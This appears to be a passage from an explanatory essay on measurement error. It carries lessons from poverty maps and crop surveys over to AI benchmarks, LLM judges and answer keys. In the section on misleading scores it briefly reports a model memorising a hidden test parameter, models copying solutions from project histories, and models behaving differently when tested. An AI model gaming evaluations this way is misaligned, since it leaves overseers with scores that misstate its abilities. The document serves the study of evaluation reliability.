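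Annotators can disagree a lot even on questions of fact. For *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), 12 academics recorded how research papers described their annotation work, including details such as the number of annotators. Their agreement was 0.585 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. The annotators then discussed their differences, and a third person decided the remaining cases.

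A disagreement between annotators that disappears in discussion was probably a slip or a misunderstanding, although a student may just give way to a professor. Having annotators relabel the same items some weeks later, as survey researchers re-interview households, would be more informative. Annotators who contradict their own earlier labels are making random errors. If two annotators each repeat their original, conflicting answers, they either disagree about the question or have understood the instructions differently.

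Labels on social questions also depend on who the annotators are. Kunilovskaya and colleagues cite studies in which annotators' demographic backgrounds influenced what they rated as offensive, and their political attitudes influenced what they labelled sexist.

### Errors that judges make

A judge that compares a response with an answer key has to recognise when two answers are the same. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, using Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 Olympiad-level problems. They edited 647 problems and set aside 247 that a judge could not mark properly, for instance because a figure was missing or the problem required a proof. Omni-Judge, the benchmark's original judge, and the newer GPT-5 mini then marked five models' answers to the remaining problems.

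Mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 cases in which the judges disagreed about an answer from GPT-5. In 14 of them, the problem or its answer key was faulty, even after the clean-up. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the others, mostly because it treated equal expressions as different. In one case, the expressions were a fraction and its simplified form. The sample contained only disagreements, so it can't be used to estimate how often both judges were wrong.

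These errors affected some models more than others. On the hardest problems, Omni-Judge scored one model 12 points lower than GPT-5 mini did, and another almost 4 points higher. Switching the judge to GPT-5 mini also changed the ranking, moving Gemini 3 Pro into first place.

Model judges without an answer key can differ in strictness. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), three judges received identical instructions for marking answers about medical treatment. Llama accepted nearly every answer on two of the criteria, while Olmo and Qwen were generally stricter. Wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers both narrow the measured gap between models, as in the earlier example. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives a correction.

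Judges that compare two responses may also be biased towards the longer one, as in the etiquette example, or the one they read first. An evaluator can detect position bias by swapping the two responses and checking whether the verdict changes. Favouritism towards models from the judge's own family is harder to detect, because those models' answers may really be better. The evaluator needs human verdicts on the same responses to tell the difference.

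### How safety labels are made

Many safety benchmarks contain requests that a model should refuse, along with harmless ones that only sound dangerous, and the label records whether refusing or helping was the better response. Land and Bikel's audit included the safety parts of three benchmarks that test judges and reward models:

| Benchmark | How its developers made the safety labels | Items flagged |
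|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Took requests from existing collections and checked by hand whether a refusal was right | 4% |
| RewardBench 2 | Had GPT-4o apply written rubrics, then checked about half by hand | 7% |
| RM-Bench | Paired responses from GPT-4o with responses from an uncensored version of Llama 3.1, then checked by hand | 5–6% |

The low percentages are only partly reassuring, because the audit had to leave out almost a quarter of the safety items, compared with about 5% of the others. It left them out mostly because every model gave the same answer. Many of these items are probably clear cases with correct labels, but if all the models make the same mistake about what is harmful, this method cannot detect it.

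Safety labels can give models credit for misunderstanding a prompt. AIR-Bench, whose categories come from government regulations and company policies, includes an item that asks, in heavy slang, for a story about a scheming South Asian "bird" who runs a technology company. The item is meant to test whether a model will write a negative stereotype of a woman. Truong and colleagues found that models that wrote about an actual bird scored better.

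AI judges disagree a good deal about safety. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three AI judges mark 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark covering 12 kinds of hazard. The choice of judge and how judges reacted to particular responses and instructions together accounted for 73% of the uncertainty in the overall score. The wording of the instructions on its own accounted for less than 0.5%. The judges disagreed mainly over borderline responses, such as whether a refusal was adequate. The analysis had no human labels, so it cannot show which judge was right.

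Raw agreement would have hidden much of this, because the judges marked 94% of the responses safe. Two annotators who each marked a random 94% of responses safe would agree 89% of the time, with a kappa of zero. An agreement rate of 89%, reported alone, is therefore very weak evidence that a safety benchmark's labels are reliable.

Deception is harder to label than harmful content. Annotators can often recognise dangerous instructions from the text alone, but a false statement may be an honest mistake. To call it deceptive, they need evidence that the model had the correct information, for example from its written reasoning or a record of the files it opened. If that record is incomplete, careful annotators can agree with one another and still be wrong.

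### When the labels are right but the score misleads

A benchmark score is also a proxy for an ability or a tendency, just as assets are a proxy for consumption in poverty mapping. Correcting the labels does not remove the difference between the score and what it is meant to measure.

Memorisation is one cause of label errors. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task description never mentioned, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorised the parameter from the software's release notes. A faulty test can therefore favour a model that has seen the answer over a more capable model that has not.

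The same thing may have happened on SWE-Bench Pro, where the top score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 23–25% of the tasks have tests or instructions that can easily cause a sound solution to fail, a model working only from the task descriptions should struggle to score much above 77%. The best models probably guessed or remembered some of the hidden requirements. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

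It is not always clear what a benchmark is meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, reviewers who independently coded the same papers agreed 95% of the time on whether a benchmark's task looked suitable, but only 61% of the time on which phenomenon it was testing. This problem may be worse for safety benchmarks, because the score has to represent behaviour outside the test, and models may behave differently when tested.

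### How often papers report label error

Kunilovskaya and colleagues used an AI model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 language-research papers published between 2018 and 2025. The papers frequently reported how many items were labelled and how the annotators were recruited. They often left out how well the annotators agreed, especially in studies that evaluate models. Reporting improved over the period but remained uneven. The sample favoured papers that mention annotation in the title or abstract, so reporting across the field may be worse than these results suggest.

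Messing surveyed ten benchmarks and three annotation studies. Some reported the uncertainty from having a limited number of items, but no benchmark broke down the uncertainty from prompt wording or other settings. Neither survey counted how many papers estimate the error rate of their own labels. Agreement between annotators is only a partial substitute for that estimate, because two annotators can make the same mistake.

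## Telling the kinds of measurement error apart

How far measurement error throws off a result depends on what the errors are related to, as well as on their size or frequency. Mean-reverting errors can hide part of an aid programme's effect, while random ones leave the estimate right on average. We therefore can't predict how far off a result will be just from knowing that a quarter of a benchmark's labels are wrong, or that a questionnaire misses a fifth of consumption.

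Proctor, Carleton and Sum (2026), in *Parameter recovery using remotely sensed variables*, describe the common patterns with one equation, the linear error model:

measured value = θ + λ × true value + u

Here θ is a constant shift, and λ is how much the measured value rises when the true value rises by one unit. The noise u averages zero and is unrelated to the true value. Economists distinguish four main kinds of error:

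| Kind | Definition | Poverty example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | λ = 1, and the noise is unrelated to everything else in the analysis | A village's average wealth, estimated from 15 random households | A model's score on a random sample of questions |
| Mean-reverting | λ is below 1, so high values look too low and low values too high | Rich households forget more of their purchases than poor ones | A judge rarely uses the ends of a ten-point scale |
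| Berkson | The truth varies around the measured value | Every household gets the average wealth of its village | Every question gets the average difficulty of its subject |
| Differential | The error is related to another variable in the analysis | Families in an aid programme understate their consumption to stay eligible | A judge favours models from its own family |

Berkson error is a special case of mean-reverting error. Households with a Berkson-type score of 40 have an average true wealth of 40. The shrunken map described earlier lacks this property, since every village it puts at 36 is really at 30. Mean-reverting error is Berkson only when the variance of its noise is exactly λ(1 − λ) times the variance of the truth.

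A good prediction model comes close to this. If the villages it predicts at 40 really averaged 45, raising those predictions to 45 would reduce its squared error.

Comparing variances is a quick way to rule out classical error. Classical noise always makes data more spread out than the truth, so data that are less spread out must contain another kind of error. Gibson and colleagues found this smaller spread in three of the seven ordinary questionnaires in the Tanzanian experiment.

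### What each kind does to a slope

Suppose the true relation between two variables, such as years of schooling (x) and consumption (y), is y = α + βx + ε, where ε is unrelated to x. The slope from an ordinary regression is cov(x, y)/var(x), the covariance of the two variables divided by the variance of x. With perfect data, this equals β.

Now put the error in the outcome, so that the researcher has ỹ = θ + λy + u instead of y. The covariance of x with ỹ is λβ·var(x) + cov(x, u), and dividing by var(x) gives

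slope = λβ + cov(x, u)/var(x)

If the error is in the explanatory variable instead, the researcher has x̃ = θ + λx + u. The covariance of x̃ with y is λβ·var(x) + cov(u, y), but the variance in the denominator has changed too, to λ²·var(x) + var(u). So

slope = [λβ·var(x) + cov(u, y)] / [λ²·var(x) + var(u)]

The terms cov(x, u) and cov(u, y) are zero unless the error is differential. Neither formula contains the shift θ, so the map that added 5 points to every village still showed the full effect of an aid programme.

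Take a true slope of 2 and a variance of 1 for x, with no differential error:

| Error | Slope when the error is in x | Slope when the error is in y |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
| Classical noise with variance 1 | 2 × 1/(1 + 1) = 1 | 2 |
| Smoothed prediction, λ = 0.5, noise variance 0.25 | 2 × 0.5/(0.25 + 0.25) = 2 | 0.5 × 2 = 1 |
| Pure shrinkage, λ = 0.7, no noise | 2 × 0.7/0.49 = 2.86 | 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 |

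The smoothed prediction has exactly Berkson error. It doesn't bias the slope when used as an explanatory variable, but it halves the slope when used as an outcome. Classical noise has the opposite effects. The same wealth map could therefore be safe for studying whether wealth affects school attendance but misleading for studying whether a new road affects wealth.

The errors also affect how certain the result appears. Classical noise in the outcome widens the margin of error, so readers can at least see that the estimate is uncertain. Shrinkage in the outcome tends to narrow the margin, so the estimate can be too small and still look precise.

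Economists call the slope's fall from 2 to 1 *attenuation*. Its size depends on the measure's *reliability*, var(x)/(var(x) + var(u)), which is 0.5 here. A reliability of 0.70, one of the figures Dillon and colleagues estimated for asset indices, would make a slope 30% too small if the errors were classical.

Researchers can estimate reliability without knowing the true values by measuring the same households twice. If the two measurements have independent classical errors with equal variance, they share only the true value, so their correlation equals the reliability. Researchers can then divide the slope by the reliability, which corrects it from 1 back to 2 in the example.

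This correction fails if the error is of another kind. Two smoothed predictions with independent noise could also have a correlation of 0.5, but the slope would already be correct, and dividing it by 0.5 would wrongly double it from 2 to 4. The correction also fails if the two measurements share the same errors. Running the same AI judge twice on the same answers may produce almost identical verdicts, but this only shows that the judge is consistent.

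Proctor and colleagues point out that control variables can make attenuation worse. Suppose household wealth has a variance of 1, with 0.8 between districts and 0.2 within them, and each household's figure has independent noise with a variance of 0.2. Across the whole country, the reliability is 1/1.2, or 0.83. Comparing only households in the same district removes most of the true variation but none of the noise, so the reliability falls to 0.2/0.4, or 0.5.

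Jakob and Heinrich (2026), in *Measuring human capital with social media data and machine learning*, provide a real case that resembles the smoothed prediction. They used 2.7 million tweets to predict average years of schooling in Mexico's 2,457 municipalities, with an R² of 0.70. Compared with census figures, the predictions were too high where schooling was low and too low where it was high. With census schooling, the slope between schooling and wealth was 0.740 whichever was the outcome. With predicted schooling, it fell to 0.549 when schooling was the outcome and rose to 0.794 when schooling was the explanatory variable.

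With pure Berkson error, λ equals R², so the two slopes would have been about 0.52 and 0.74. Both actual slopes were somewhat higher. A likely reason is what Jakob and Heinrich call *correlated learning*. Twitter use depends on income as well as education, so the model's predictions of schooling partly reflect wealth, which makes the error differential.

### Why errors in yes/no labels are never classical

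A consumption figure can be too high or too low whatever the truth is, but the direction of an error in a yes/no label depends on the truth. The label for a poor household (1) can only be too low, and the label for a household that is not poor (0) can only be too high. Errors in such labels are therefore always negatively correlated with the truth, as both Proctor and colleagues and *Remote Control* (Gordon, Ayers and colleagues, 2025) note.

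The linear error model still applies. Let sensitivity be the share of true positives that a labeller marks positive, and specificity the share of true negatives that it marks negative. Then

average label = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate

so λ is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. The judge in the earlier example, which accepted 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, has a λ of 0.7. This is why it lost 30% of the gap between two models.

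Lee and colleagues use a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, which gives a λ of 0.6. A model that is right half the time scores 60% with this judge, and one that is right 95% of the time scores 87%. The score matches the model's true accuracy only when that accuracy is 75%, so an evaluator who tested the judge on such a model would conclude that the judge was unbiased.

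When the thing being labelled is rare, yes/no errors do much more damage in an explanatory variable than in an outcome. Suppose that 50 of a chatbot's 1,000 replies are harmful, and that a judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. It flags 45 of the harmful replies and 95 of the harmless ones, so only 32% of the flagged replies are harmful. If users complain about harmful replies 40 percentage points more often than about harmless ones, the measured gap between flagged and unflagged replies will be only about 13 points. When the same verdicts are the outcome in a comparison of two chatbots' rates of harm, the measured difference shrinks by only 20%.

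### Errors that differ between the things compared

If a judge is better than chance, non-differential error usually shrinks the measured gap between two models but leaves the better one ahead. Differential error can reverse the order. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives an example in which a new version of an AI system raises the true pass rate by 2 points, to 65%, but the judge is 3 points less likely to recognise a right answer from the new version. As a result, the measured pass rate falls by 0.25 points. The figures imply a λ of 0.85 for the old version, which alone would shrink the measured gain to 1.7 points. The judge's lower sensitivity to the new version's right answers then lowers the measured pass rate by 3% of 65 points, or 1.95 points.

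This is a particular problem for developers, who mostly compare each version of a system with the one before. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) splits the judged difference between two versions into the true difference multiplied by λ, plus a differential part. When the versions are close, the true difference is small, so shrinking it adds little error, and most of the error comes from the differential part.

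*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* also proves that a judge can reverse the sign of the difference between two versions even if it treats them identically on every task. Suppose that the new version succeeds on 12 essay tasks that the old one failed, and fails 6 arithmetic tasks that the old one passed. If λ is 0.3 for essays and 0.9 for arithmetic, the judge will record 3.6 gains and 5.4 losses on average, a net change of −1.8 tasks when the true change is +6.

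A judge's overall accuracy is a poor guide to this risk. According to *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), the bias in a comparison depends on the difference in signed error between the two groups, where wrong acceptances count as plus and wrong rejections as minus. Suppose two chatbots each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. A judge that wrongly rejects 10 of the first chatbot's answers and makes no other mistakes is 95% accurate, but it scores the chatbots 10 points apart. A judge that wrongly rejects 10 answers from each chatbot and wrongly accepts 10 from each is only 80% accurate, but it correctly scores them as tied.

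According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), developers often build a judging system to measure one model's accuracy and then reuse it to compare models.

### Four causal diagrams

Gordon and colleagues classify errors by their causes instead of by their statistical properties. They study predictions used as outcomes, and their main application is satellite maps of forest. In each of their four diagrams, a treatment X affects an outcome Y, and a model's prediction of Y contains an error ν. The diagrams differ in what affects ν:

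- **Classical:** Nothing else in the diagram affects the error.
- **Outcome-induced:** The true outcome affects the error. For example, satellites underestimate air pollution where it is heaviest. Mean-reverting error in poverty maps has this form, as does that of a judge that avoids extreme scores.
- **Confounder-induced:** Some unobserved factor affects both the error and who gets the treatment. Moist soil might make landowners more likely to join a conservation scheme, and also make their land look greener from space. In AI evaluation, a company might send its hardest questions to its newest model, and the judge might make more mistakes on hard questions.
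- **Treatment-induced:** The treatment changes the error. Farmers who receive cash might plant irrigated crops that the model mistakes for forest. Similarly, a new training method might make a chatbot's answers longer, and the judge might favour long answers.

Proctor and colleagues describe a treatment-induced error in measuring income. A satellite model may have learned that places with more livestock are richer, partly because rich people buy animals. If a charity then gives livestock to randomly chosen families, the model will overestimate their income, and the programme will look more successful than it was.

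Random assignment protects against confounder-induced bias, but not against outcome-induced or treatment-induced bias. When treatment is random, a factor such as soil moisture cannot influence which areas receive it. Without randomisation, confounder-induced bias is easy to overlook because the factor responsible need not affect the true outcome, so a researcher who lists the causes of deforestation might never think of soil moisture.

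Researchers disagree somewhat about how often machine learning produces errors related to the treatment. Fong and Tyler, cited by Gordon and colleagues, argue that such errors are unlikely because a model would sacrifice accuracy by making them. Gordon and colleagues reply that training data are limited and sometimes unrepresentative, and that the inputs are less informative for some places than for others, so a model may minimise its total error at the expense of a particular group. The Mexican schooling predictions support this reply, since their errors were strongly related to the true values even though the model explained 70% of the variation.

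### Testing for bias with a trusted sample

If a prediction is used as the outcome, the bias that it adds to the slope is cov(ν, X)/var(X). This is also the slope from a regression of the errors on X, which gives Gordon and colleagues a simple test:

1. Collect trusted labels for a representative sample of cases.
2. Subtract the trusted label from the prediction to get each case's error.
3. Regress the errors on the variable of interest. The slope estimates the bias.

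When X indicates which of two models wrote an answer, the test is to subtract the judge's error in one model's pass rate from its error in the other's. If the judge overstates one pass rate by 4 points and the other by 1, the measured gap is off by 3 points.

A model's errors can distort later estimates even when they average out to nearly zero. In a test on hand-labelled satellite images of West African drylands, Gordon and colleagues' standard model had an average error near zero, but it tended to detect nonexistent forest close to roads and miss real forest further away. This distorted the estimated relation between roads and forest.

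The test measures only the total bias, of which mean-reverting error contributes (λ − 1)β and differential error contributes the rest. To separate them, an evaluator can regress the predictions on both the trusted labels and X. The coefficient on the trusted labels estimates λ. If the coefficient on X is clearly different from zero, the error depends on X even among cases with the same true value, so it is differential. This method assumes that the errors follow the linear model.

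Classical noise in the trusted labels affects the two regressions differently. In Gordon and colleagues' test, the labels are part of the outcome, so noise only makes the estimate less precise. In the second regression they are an explanatory variable, so the same noise biases the estimate of λ downward and can make a good prediction look mean-reverting. Neither regression can detect a bias that the trusted labels share with the predictions, for example if human graders favour long answers as much as the judge does.

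The main practical difficulty is that the test needs many labels. In a simulation by Gordon and colleagues with a true bias of 0.025, it needed more than 2,500 labelled points to detect the bias 80% of the time. AI judges require similar numbers. If a judge misjudges 10% of answers, detecting a 2-percentage-point difference in its signed error between two models would take about 4,000 trusted labels per model, assuming separate random samples of answers. A check on 200 answers would detect only gross favouritism, so finding "no significant bias" would be weak evidence that the judge treats the models equally.

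### When correcting one error makes things worse

These formulas cover error in a single variable. When two variables have related errors, correcting only one can increase the bias. Abay, Abate and colleagues (2019), in *Correlated non-classical measurement errors, ‘Second best’ policy inference*, showed this with data on Ethiopian wheat farms.

Economists have long observed that small plots seem to produce more per hectare than large ones, and advocates of land reform have used this to support their case. But most of the evidence relies on farmers' own estimates of their harvests and plot sizes. For the Ethiopian study, survey staff measured plots with a compass and rope. They also estimated each harvest with a *crop cut*, in which they harvested and weighed the wheat from one randomly placed four-by-four-metre square.

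In Abay and colleagues' 2018 discussion paper of the same title, farmers overstated the area of plots of up to an eighth of a hectare by 150% on average, and the harvest by 250%. On plots of more than one hectare, they understated the area by 28% and overstated the harvest by 44%. Among plots of the same true size, a 10% larger overstatement of the area went with roughly a 4% larger overstatement of the harvest.

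The discussion paper estimates the relation between plot size and yield, both in logarithms, for 360 plots and with each combination of measures:

| Harvest | Plot size | Slope | Change in yield when plot size doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop cut | Compass and rope | −0.104 (not significant) | −7% |
| Farmer's estimate | Compass and rope | −0.668 | −37% |
| Crop cut | Farmer's estimate | −0.579 | −33% |
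| Farmer's estimate | Farmer's estimate | −0.187 | −12% |

When both variables are measured accurately, there is no clear relation between plot size and productivity. Using the farmers' figures for both gives a slope that is slightly too steep. Correcting only one makes small plots look far more productive than they are.

The error-regression test accounts exactly for the −0.668. When only the harvest contains errors, the bias is the slope from regressing the harvest errors on true plot size. That slope was −0.564, and adding it to −0.104 gives −0.668. When both figures come from the farmer, much of the error cancels. For example, a farmer who reports twice the true plot size and twice the true harvest still gives the right yield.

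In the 2019 version, the slope with both variables corrected did not differ significantly from the slope with neither corrected. Simulations by Abay and colleagues also suggest that paying to measure only one variable accurately may be a mistake when the errors are large and correlated.

The crop cut and the rope measurement are trusted labels, but they also have limits. The small square harvested in a crop cut may not represent the whole plot. In a follow-up with data from four African countries, Abay, Bevis and Barrett found that farmers partly misreport the size of their plots and partly misperceive it. To explain how much fertiliser a farmer buys, a researcher may therefore need the size the farmer believes the plot to be, rather than the rope measurement.

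The Ethiopian result suggests that correcting a benchmark's answer key but not its judge could make a comparison of models less accurate. This is an inference from the algebra and the farm data, since Abay and colleagues did not study AI. Suppose model A truly answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and model B answers 70. Because of errors in the key, a perfect judge would mark six of A's correct answers and two of B's as wrong, giving scores of 74 and 68. The actual judge also accepts four of A's wrong answers, but none of B's, which raises A to 78. The measured lead is then 10 points, the same as the true lead. Once the key is corrected, A scores 84 and B scores 70, so the measured lead is 14 points.

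The errors may also cancel because the judge corrects for mistakes in the key. A judge that accepts a correct answer when the key's entry is wrong departs from its instructions but gives the right score. Replacing it with a program that follows the key exactly would make the scores worse until someone also corrected the key.

An evaluator can check for such effects by copying the Ethiopian design on a small sample. The judge and careful human graders each grade the same answers with both the old and the repaired key, and the evaluator compares the gap between the models across the four combinations. If repairing the key alone moves the judge's gap further from the one human graders find with the repaired key, the judge also needs correcting before the new scores can replace the old ones.

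## Correcting an accuracy score for noisy test labels

Errors in reference labels can harm a model's training and also distort its score when it is tested. Burke and colleagues measured the two effects separately. They trained a model to predict wealth from night lights, using wealth data for about 4,000 African villages. They then made the data worse in one of three ways, by shifting the villages' recorded locations further, averaging each village over fewer households, or adding random errors to the wealth figures. They retrained the model at each level of noise and scored it on villages left out of the training, once against figures with the same kind of noise and once against the unaltered figures.

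Scores measured against the noisy figures fell as the noise grew, but scores measured against the unaltered figures hardly changed, even when the training data were very noisy.

The difference arises because a model learns from many villages at once. Suppose 100 villages look alike from the air and have an average wealth of 40. Random errors might put one village's label at 25 and another's at 55, but the labels still average about 40, so the model learns to predict 40. A test compares each prediction with a single label. If a village's true wealth is 40 and its label is 55, a correct prediction is scored as 15 points off.

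This only works when labels are fairly plentiful and their errors are mostly random. Night lights are also coarse, so the result for misplaced villages might not carry over to models that use detailed daytime images. The "unaltered" figures still contained the survey's own errors, so even the better scores were probably too low.

*Eyes in the Sky, Boots on the Ground* (Lobell, Azzari and colleagues, 2019) found the same pattern in Ugandan maize yields without adding any noise. The researchers took an eight-by-eight-metre crop cut from each of 463 plots and also harvested 211 of those plots in full. They trained a satellite model on the crop cuts from plots of at least 0.1 hectares that grew only maize. The model explained 28% of the variation in the crop cuts but 54% of the variation in the full harvests. The crop cuts explained 47% of the variation in the full harvests, so the model predicted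 the full harvests slightly better than its own training data did.

That lead is fragile because few fields had full harvests. Dropping one field with a very high yield lowered the score of a similar model trained on the full harvests by about 15 points, to 43%. Farmers' reports were much worse training data than crop cuts. The reports averaged 1.83 tonnes per hectare, more than double the average from the full harvests, and a model trained on them overestimated yields too.

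Burke and colleagues recommend keeping the best data for testing, since testing needs far fewer labels than training. When nobody has collected trusted labels, as is often the case, a second noisy measurement can help.

### The two-measurement correction

Lobell, Di Tommaso and colleagues (2021), in *Twice Is Nice*, show how to estimate a map's correlation with the truth from two ground measurements that both contain errors. Let Y be the true value for each place, S the satellite estimate, and G₁ and G₂ the two ground measurements. Suppose each ground measurement equals the truth plus an error that is unrelated to the truth, the satellite estimate and the other measurement's error.

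1. The error in G₁ adds nothing to its covariance with S, but it does increase the variance of G₁. The correlation therefore shrinks in proportion to how well G₁ tracks the truth: r(S,G₁) = r(S,Y) × r(Y,G₁).
2. In the same way, r(S,G₂) = r(S,Y) × r(Y,G₂).
3. The two ground measurements have only the truth in common, so r(G₁,G₂) = r(Y,G₁) × r(Y,G₂).
4. Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives

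r²(S,Y) = r(S,G₁) × r(S,G₂) / r(G₁,G₂)

Every term on the right-hand side can be calculated without knowing the truth. If all three correlations are 0.5, the naive score is 0.5² = 0.25, but the corrected score is 0.5 × 0.5/0.5 = 0.50. The map explains half of the true variation, twice as much as the naive score indicates.

Researchers who have two measurements usually average them. In this example, averaging would raise the naive score only from 0.25 to 0.33, because the average is still noisy. *Twice Is Nice* therefore recommends keeping the measurements separate and taking two small crop cuts from a field instead of a single large one.

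When the two measurements are equally noisy, r(G₁,G₂) is their reliability, and the correction amounts to dividing the naive r² by it. Reliability is also the highest r² even a perfect map could reach against either measurement. A map with an r² of 0.45 against labels with a reliability of 0.5 is therefore close to the maximum possible score.

The formula does not require the satellite's errors to be classical. Simulations in *Twice Is Nice* confirm that it also gives the right answer for a map with Berkson error. But r² is a squared correlation, so neither the naive nor the corrected version penalises a map for being too high everywhere.

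The correction is unreliable with few sites, because the errors in a small sample can be correlated by chance. In the simulations, the corrected score was typically off by up to 0.10 with 20 sites, and by less than 0.05 with more than about 100.

### Results for villages and crops

For household consumption, *Twice Is Nice* gets its two measurements by splitting each village's surveyed households into two random halves. Lobell and his co-authors used two years of LSMS surveys from each of Ethiopia, Nigeria and Tanzania. They trained a night-lights model on 60% of the villages and tested it on the rest. The corrected r² was higher than the naive r² calculated against all of a village's households, by a mean of 0.2 and a median of 0.16.

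The gains were largest in Tanzania and Nigeria. In Ethiopia the corrected score stayed low because night lights had almost no relation to measured consumption, and dividing a correlation near zero by the reliability leaves it near zero.

This gain is about as large as the gap between asset and consumption scores in many countries. Maps may therefore predict consumption less well than assets partly because surveys measure it less well. The same-survey comparison by Jean and colleagues does not rule this out, since interviewers can record a television more accurately than a week's meals. The number of households also matters. In *Twice Is Nice*, the asset surveys averaged 25 households per village and the consumption surveys averaged 10, so each half of a consumption sample had about five.

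Splitting a village's households into two halves removes the effect of sampling noise and of mistakes that differ from household to household, but not the effect of a displaced location, because both halves have the same wrong coordinates.

The results for crops depended heavily on how well the ground measurements agreed:

| Crop | Ground measurements | Correlation between them | Naive r² | Corrected r² |
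|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maize, Uganda | Two small crop cuts | 0.42 (estimated) | About 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Sorghum, Mali | Farmer's report and crop cut | 0.32 | 0.07 and 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Wheat, Nepal | Two crop cuts | 0.93 | 0.41 and 0.43 | 0.45 |

Uganda is the only one of the three with trusted labels to check the correction against. The full harvests gave an r² of 0.56, close to the corrected 0.52. The Ugandan crop cuts came from adjacent squares, which resemble each other more than two random squares do, so Lobell and his co-authors had to use an earlier season's data to estimate the correlation between independent crop cuts. If they had estimated 0.35 instead of 0.42, the corrected score would have been 0.62. Combining crop cuts with farmers' reports gave more than 0.8, but that result came from only 43 fields and had a very wide margin of error.

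### When an answer key is wrong

Benchmark answers are usually either right or wrong, so evaluators need a version of the correction for accuracy. Suppose that a share e of the entries in a yes/no key are wrong, and that a model's true accuracy is a. The model matches the key when both are right. It also matches when both are wrong, since a yes/no question has only one wrong answer. If the model's errors are independent of the key's, then

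measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + (1 − 2e)a

If 5% of the answer key is wrong on a test with two options per question, measured accuracy is 0.05 + 0.9a, where a is true accuracy. A model that is truly 95% accurate scores 90.5%, and a perfect model scores 95%. With four options, the 95% model would score slightly less, about 90.3%, because when the model and the key are both wrong, they would not always give the same answer.

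To correct a score s, the evaluator reverses the formula: a = (s − e)/(1 − 2e). This requires a good estimate of e. If the measured score is 90.5% and the key's error rate is somewhere between 3% and 7%, the true accuracy could be anywhere from 93.1% to 97.1%.

Noisy labels also make a test less precise. Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, calculate how many noisy items give the same precision as one perfectly labelled item. For a model that is 95% accurate and an answer key with a known error rate of 5%, the formula above implies about 2.2.

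*TamilEOT* (2026), which introduces a data set for detecting when a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished talking, estimates e from two sources of labels. A listener checked 197 clips and found that the labels were 99.3% accurate where the two sources agreed, 93.5% accurate where they did not, and 97.1% accurate overall. The best model scored 86.1%. If its errors were independent of the errors in the labels, its true accuracy would be about 88.4%, and faulty labels would explain little of the gap between its score and 100%.

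Errors in the reference labels can distort other measures more than they distort accuracy. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* gives an example with 1,000 cases, of which 100 are truly positive. The classifier is right about 80% of the positives and 80% of the negatives, and the reference labels are right about 90% of each. If the classifier's errors are independent of the label errors, measured accuracy falls only from 80% to 74%, but measured sensitivity falls from 80% to 50%. Half of the cases labeled positive are really negative, and the classifier correctly rejects most of them. An evaluator would face the same problem when testing a detector of rare harmful replies.

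With two independent keys, the evaluator does not need to know either error rate. Let s₁ and s₂ be the model's scores against the keys and q the share of items on which the keys agree. Then

(2a − 1)² = (2s₁ − 1)(2s₂ − 1)/(2q − 1)

This is the two-measurement correction again, with each agreement rate rescaled so that 50%, the rate expected by chance, becomes zero. If the model scores 90.5% against each key and the keys agree with each other on 90.5% of items, the right-hand side is 0.81 and the model's true accuracy is 95%.

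### What shared errors do to the score

Both versions of the correction require the errors to be independent. The correction is too small if the two references share errors, and the score is too high if the model shares errors with the references.

The example with three correlations of 0.5 shows the size of the problem. Those correlations arise when the map and both ground measurements each equal the truth plus noise that varies as much as the truth does. Now suppose that half of the noise variance comes from an error that some of them share:

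| Shared error | Correlation of map with ground | Correlation of ground measurements | Naive r² | Corrected r² | True r² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Between the ground measurements | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Between all three | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

In the second row, the shared error makes the ground measurements look more reliable than they are. This could easily happen with split villages, since households in one area may have the same reasons to under-report, and the same interviewers may visit both halves. *Twice Is Nice* acknowledges that its corrected scores would then be too low. The Nepalese crop cuts may be another case. Their correlation of 0.93 could mean that crops grew evenly on irrigated fields, or that the two samples were not independent.

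The third row is more worrying because even the naive score is too high. A model can learn an error from its training labels, and if the test labels contain the same error, repeating it raises the model's score. For instance, a satellite model trained on the Tanzanian household diaries would learn to predict too little consumption in towns, and testing it against more of the same diaries would overstate its accuracy.

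Shared errors affect answer keys in the same way. Suppose again that 5% of a yes/no key is wrong and the model is truly 95% accurate. The model scores 90% if its mistakes all fall on items where the key is right, and 100% if it makes exactly the same mistakes as the key. If its mistakes are independent of the key's, its expected score is 90.5%, near the bottom of this range.

An evaluator has to infer the true accuracy from the measured score. Each wrong entry in the answer key can change the count of correct answers by at most one, so if a fraction e of the entries are wrong, the true accuracy lies within e of the measured score. At the 6.49% error rate estimated for MMLU, a measured score of 90% could mean a true accuracy between 83.5% and 96.5%.

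Where the truth lies in that range depends on how often the model reproduces the key's mistakes. If it matches a share m of the wrong entries, then for yes/no questions

true accuracy = s + e(1 − 2m)

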